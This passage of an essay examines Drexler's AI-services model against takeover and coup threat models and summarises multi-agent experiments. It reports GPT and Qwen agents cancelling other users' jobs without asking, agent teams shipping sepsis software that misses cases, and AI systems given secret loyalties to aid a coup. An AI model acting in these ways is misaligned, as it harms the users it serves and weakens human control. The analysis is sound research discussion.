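| Training may create a hidden optimiser with a different goal | Competition may create a process that benefits nobody, as when scientists spend ever more time on grant applications just to keep up with each other |
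| It is hard to keep an agent open to correction as it becomes more powerful | It is hard to build security services that go on protecting people as the economy around them becomes more powerful |

The European Union spent years drafting an AI law that sorted applications by how dangerous they were. Those categories became a problem when ChatGPT made it obvious that a model's abilities depended heavily on the size of its training run, whatever the model's intended use.

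Kulveit offers no formal version of the hypothesis, and a list of matching problems doesn't prove that they are equally serious. But the comparison undermines the hope that replacing one agent with many services makes the old problems disappear. In 2023, Kulveit guessed that most of the existential risk nobody was dealing with came from the services.

### Well-behaved agents in groups

Nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy, but researchers can test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well together.

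*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives a simple example of a bad outcome that no agent has to intend. In the experiment, 50 GPT agents chose between roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow a routing tip, made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

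Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

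No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many lives to risk in order to save money.

Single agents generally chose more safety than teams of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On another task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's overall ability nor its result on a different task predicted how it would behave in a team.

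The sepsis teams suffered from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They tested the finished software less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Averaged over the models, the single agents' software caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

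These results are awkward for Drexler. He relies on services keeping to bounded tasks, but the programmers kept to theirs and still let a dangerous product through. He also relies on mutual criticism, but reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent given much broader authority, which was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

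All the models came from Anthropic, and one of them classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

Those teams had a single client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people, which is closer to an economy of services. In 77 scenarios, several users needed the same limited resource, and either one coordinator acted for everyone or each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

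| Shared resource | What the score measures | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

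In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it.

Larger groups of agents often did very little. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so an operator who looked only at total output would have favoured the agents that interfered.

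Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies. With a lead that ranked jobs by value, groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. When they reran failed attempts at the group orders, blocking each order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, while trying again without that change fixed about 46%. These results are encouraging for Drexler because they suggest that separate agents can work well under good rules. But each remedy suited one setting and needed someone who could impose it, and there may be no such person in an economy that develops on its own.

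### How long a lead has to be

A person or company could also use AI services to take control deliberately. They would need what Drexler calls a superpower, an ability greater than that of the rest of civilisation combined, so their success would depend on how far ahead they were.

Drexler admits that fast growth driven by private tools could create such a lead. The research would still consist of the same separate tasks, so his model could be entirely right about how AI develops and one company could still end up in control.

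The same lead in time matters much more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable as the runner-up.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

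Suppose a leader has 20 rivals, each six months behind and with as many chips as the leader, and suppose that capabilities add up. If capability doubles every year, the rivals together have about 14 times the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the leader has about three times as much as all of them combined, which would count as a superpower.

Amodei describes leads that are usually a few months between American companies and at most a year over Chinese models. If capability doubles roughly every four months, as task length has, no company is close to a monopoly on it. Monthly doubling would be much faster than any rate measured so far.

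The calculation is crude, though. Capability is not one quantity, and software that is 64 times as efficient won't make its owner 64 times as likely to win a war. A lead may also shrink if rivals copy a method or steal a model. If a company keeps its best system to itself, it may be further ahead than outsiders can tell from its products.

### Taking over one country

Someone could seize a single country without being more powerful than the rest of the world. Coups have always required soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse to take part. If AI services can do their jobs, those refusals are no longer an obstacle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) singles out three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into them, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

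None of these dangers requires an AI with ambitions of its own. A service that does exactly what its client asks would satisfy someone worried about runaway agents, but it is dangerous if the client is planning a coup. Having services check each other helps only if the client doesn't also control the services that do the checking.

Drexler mentions two policies without choosing between them. Governments could favour a central developer because it would be easier to control, or they could spread complementary capabilities among organisations that depend on one another and can see one another's work. The second policy looks better for preventing a coup. If one organisation trains the models, another runs the chips and a third tests for secret loyalties, a conspirator has to win over all three. In the team experiments, however, a single lead with wide authority often made the group work better.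 A safety lead that can change any part of a system is useful for finding faults, but it is also a good target for anyone who wants to take over the system.

### Would there be time to prepare?

Drexler's most ambitious answer to hostile agents is to build defences before they appear. He imagines a period of "unopposed preparation", when superintelligent services already exist but no AGI agent yet opposes the people using them. The work would go roughly like this:

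1. AI teams compete as attackers and defenders in simulations. The simulated physics favours the attackers, and the defenders compensate with far greater resources.
2. People install the winning defences early, with a wide margin of safety.
3. Surveillance establishes the most that any untrusted group could physically do.
4. Security services act on what the surveillance finds, as mildly as safety allows.

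In a world with advanced AI services, an AGI agent could be superintelligent without having superpowers. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Those proofs cover only the properties that people thought to specify, so an agent could still bribe an administrator.

Human opposition might be harder to avoid. Drexler rejects the idea of an AGI agent that takes control of the world for everyone's benefit, partly because powerful governments would act first to stop it. They might react the same way to a worldwide system of surveillance and enforcement. He sets these political questions aside as "thorny". Kulveit describes three ways security services could fail: they could be overwhelmed by stronger forces, turn into a dictatorship, or develop into something people no longer understand.

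Dai objected that the period of preparation might never exist. Drexler argues that superintelligent services *can* come before AGI agents, but his plan needs them to come long before. Dai saw no reason why someone wouldn't build an agent out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough.

Shah had replied that such an agent wouldn't be far enough ahead of everyone else's services to succeed. Dai argued that, in that case, no special preparation would be needed, because police and armies with good services could deal with an agent as they would with any human enemy. Shah then suggested that Drexler had written the section mainly for critics who, like Shah, expected agents to outperform services. But those critics have the most reason to expect somebody to build an agent early.

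Experience since then favours Dai. The first agents built on GPT-4 appeared within weeks of the model's release, though they were weak and were not AGI agents in Drexler's sense.

Fast growth also speeds up some parts of preparation more than others. Suppose a country needs five years to design new defences and then three to replace vulnerable equipment. If AI cuts the design work to two months but replacement still takes three years, the whole job takes a little over three years instead of eight. An attacker who needs only software doesn't face that three-year delay.

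Drexler's plan could still work in a weaker form, in which agents exist but defences stay ahead of them. Defenders could have far more computing power than any one attacker. They would have to start with the services available now and strengthen their defences with each new generation, while other people used the same services to build better agents.
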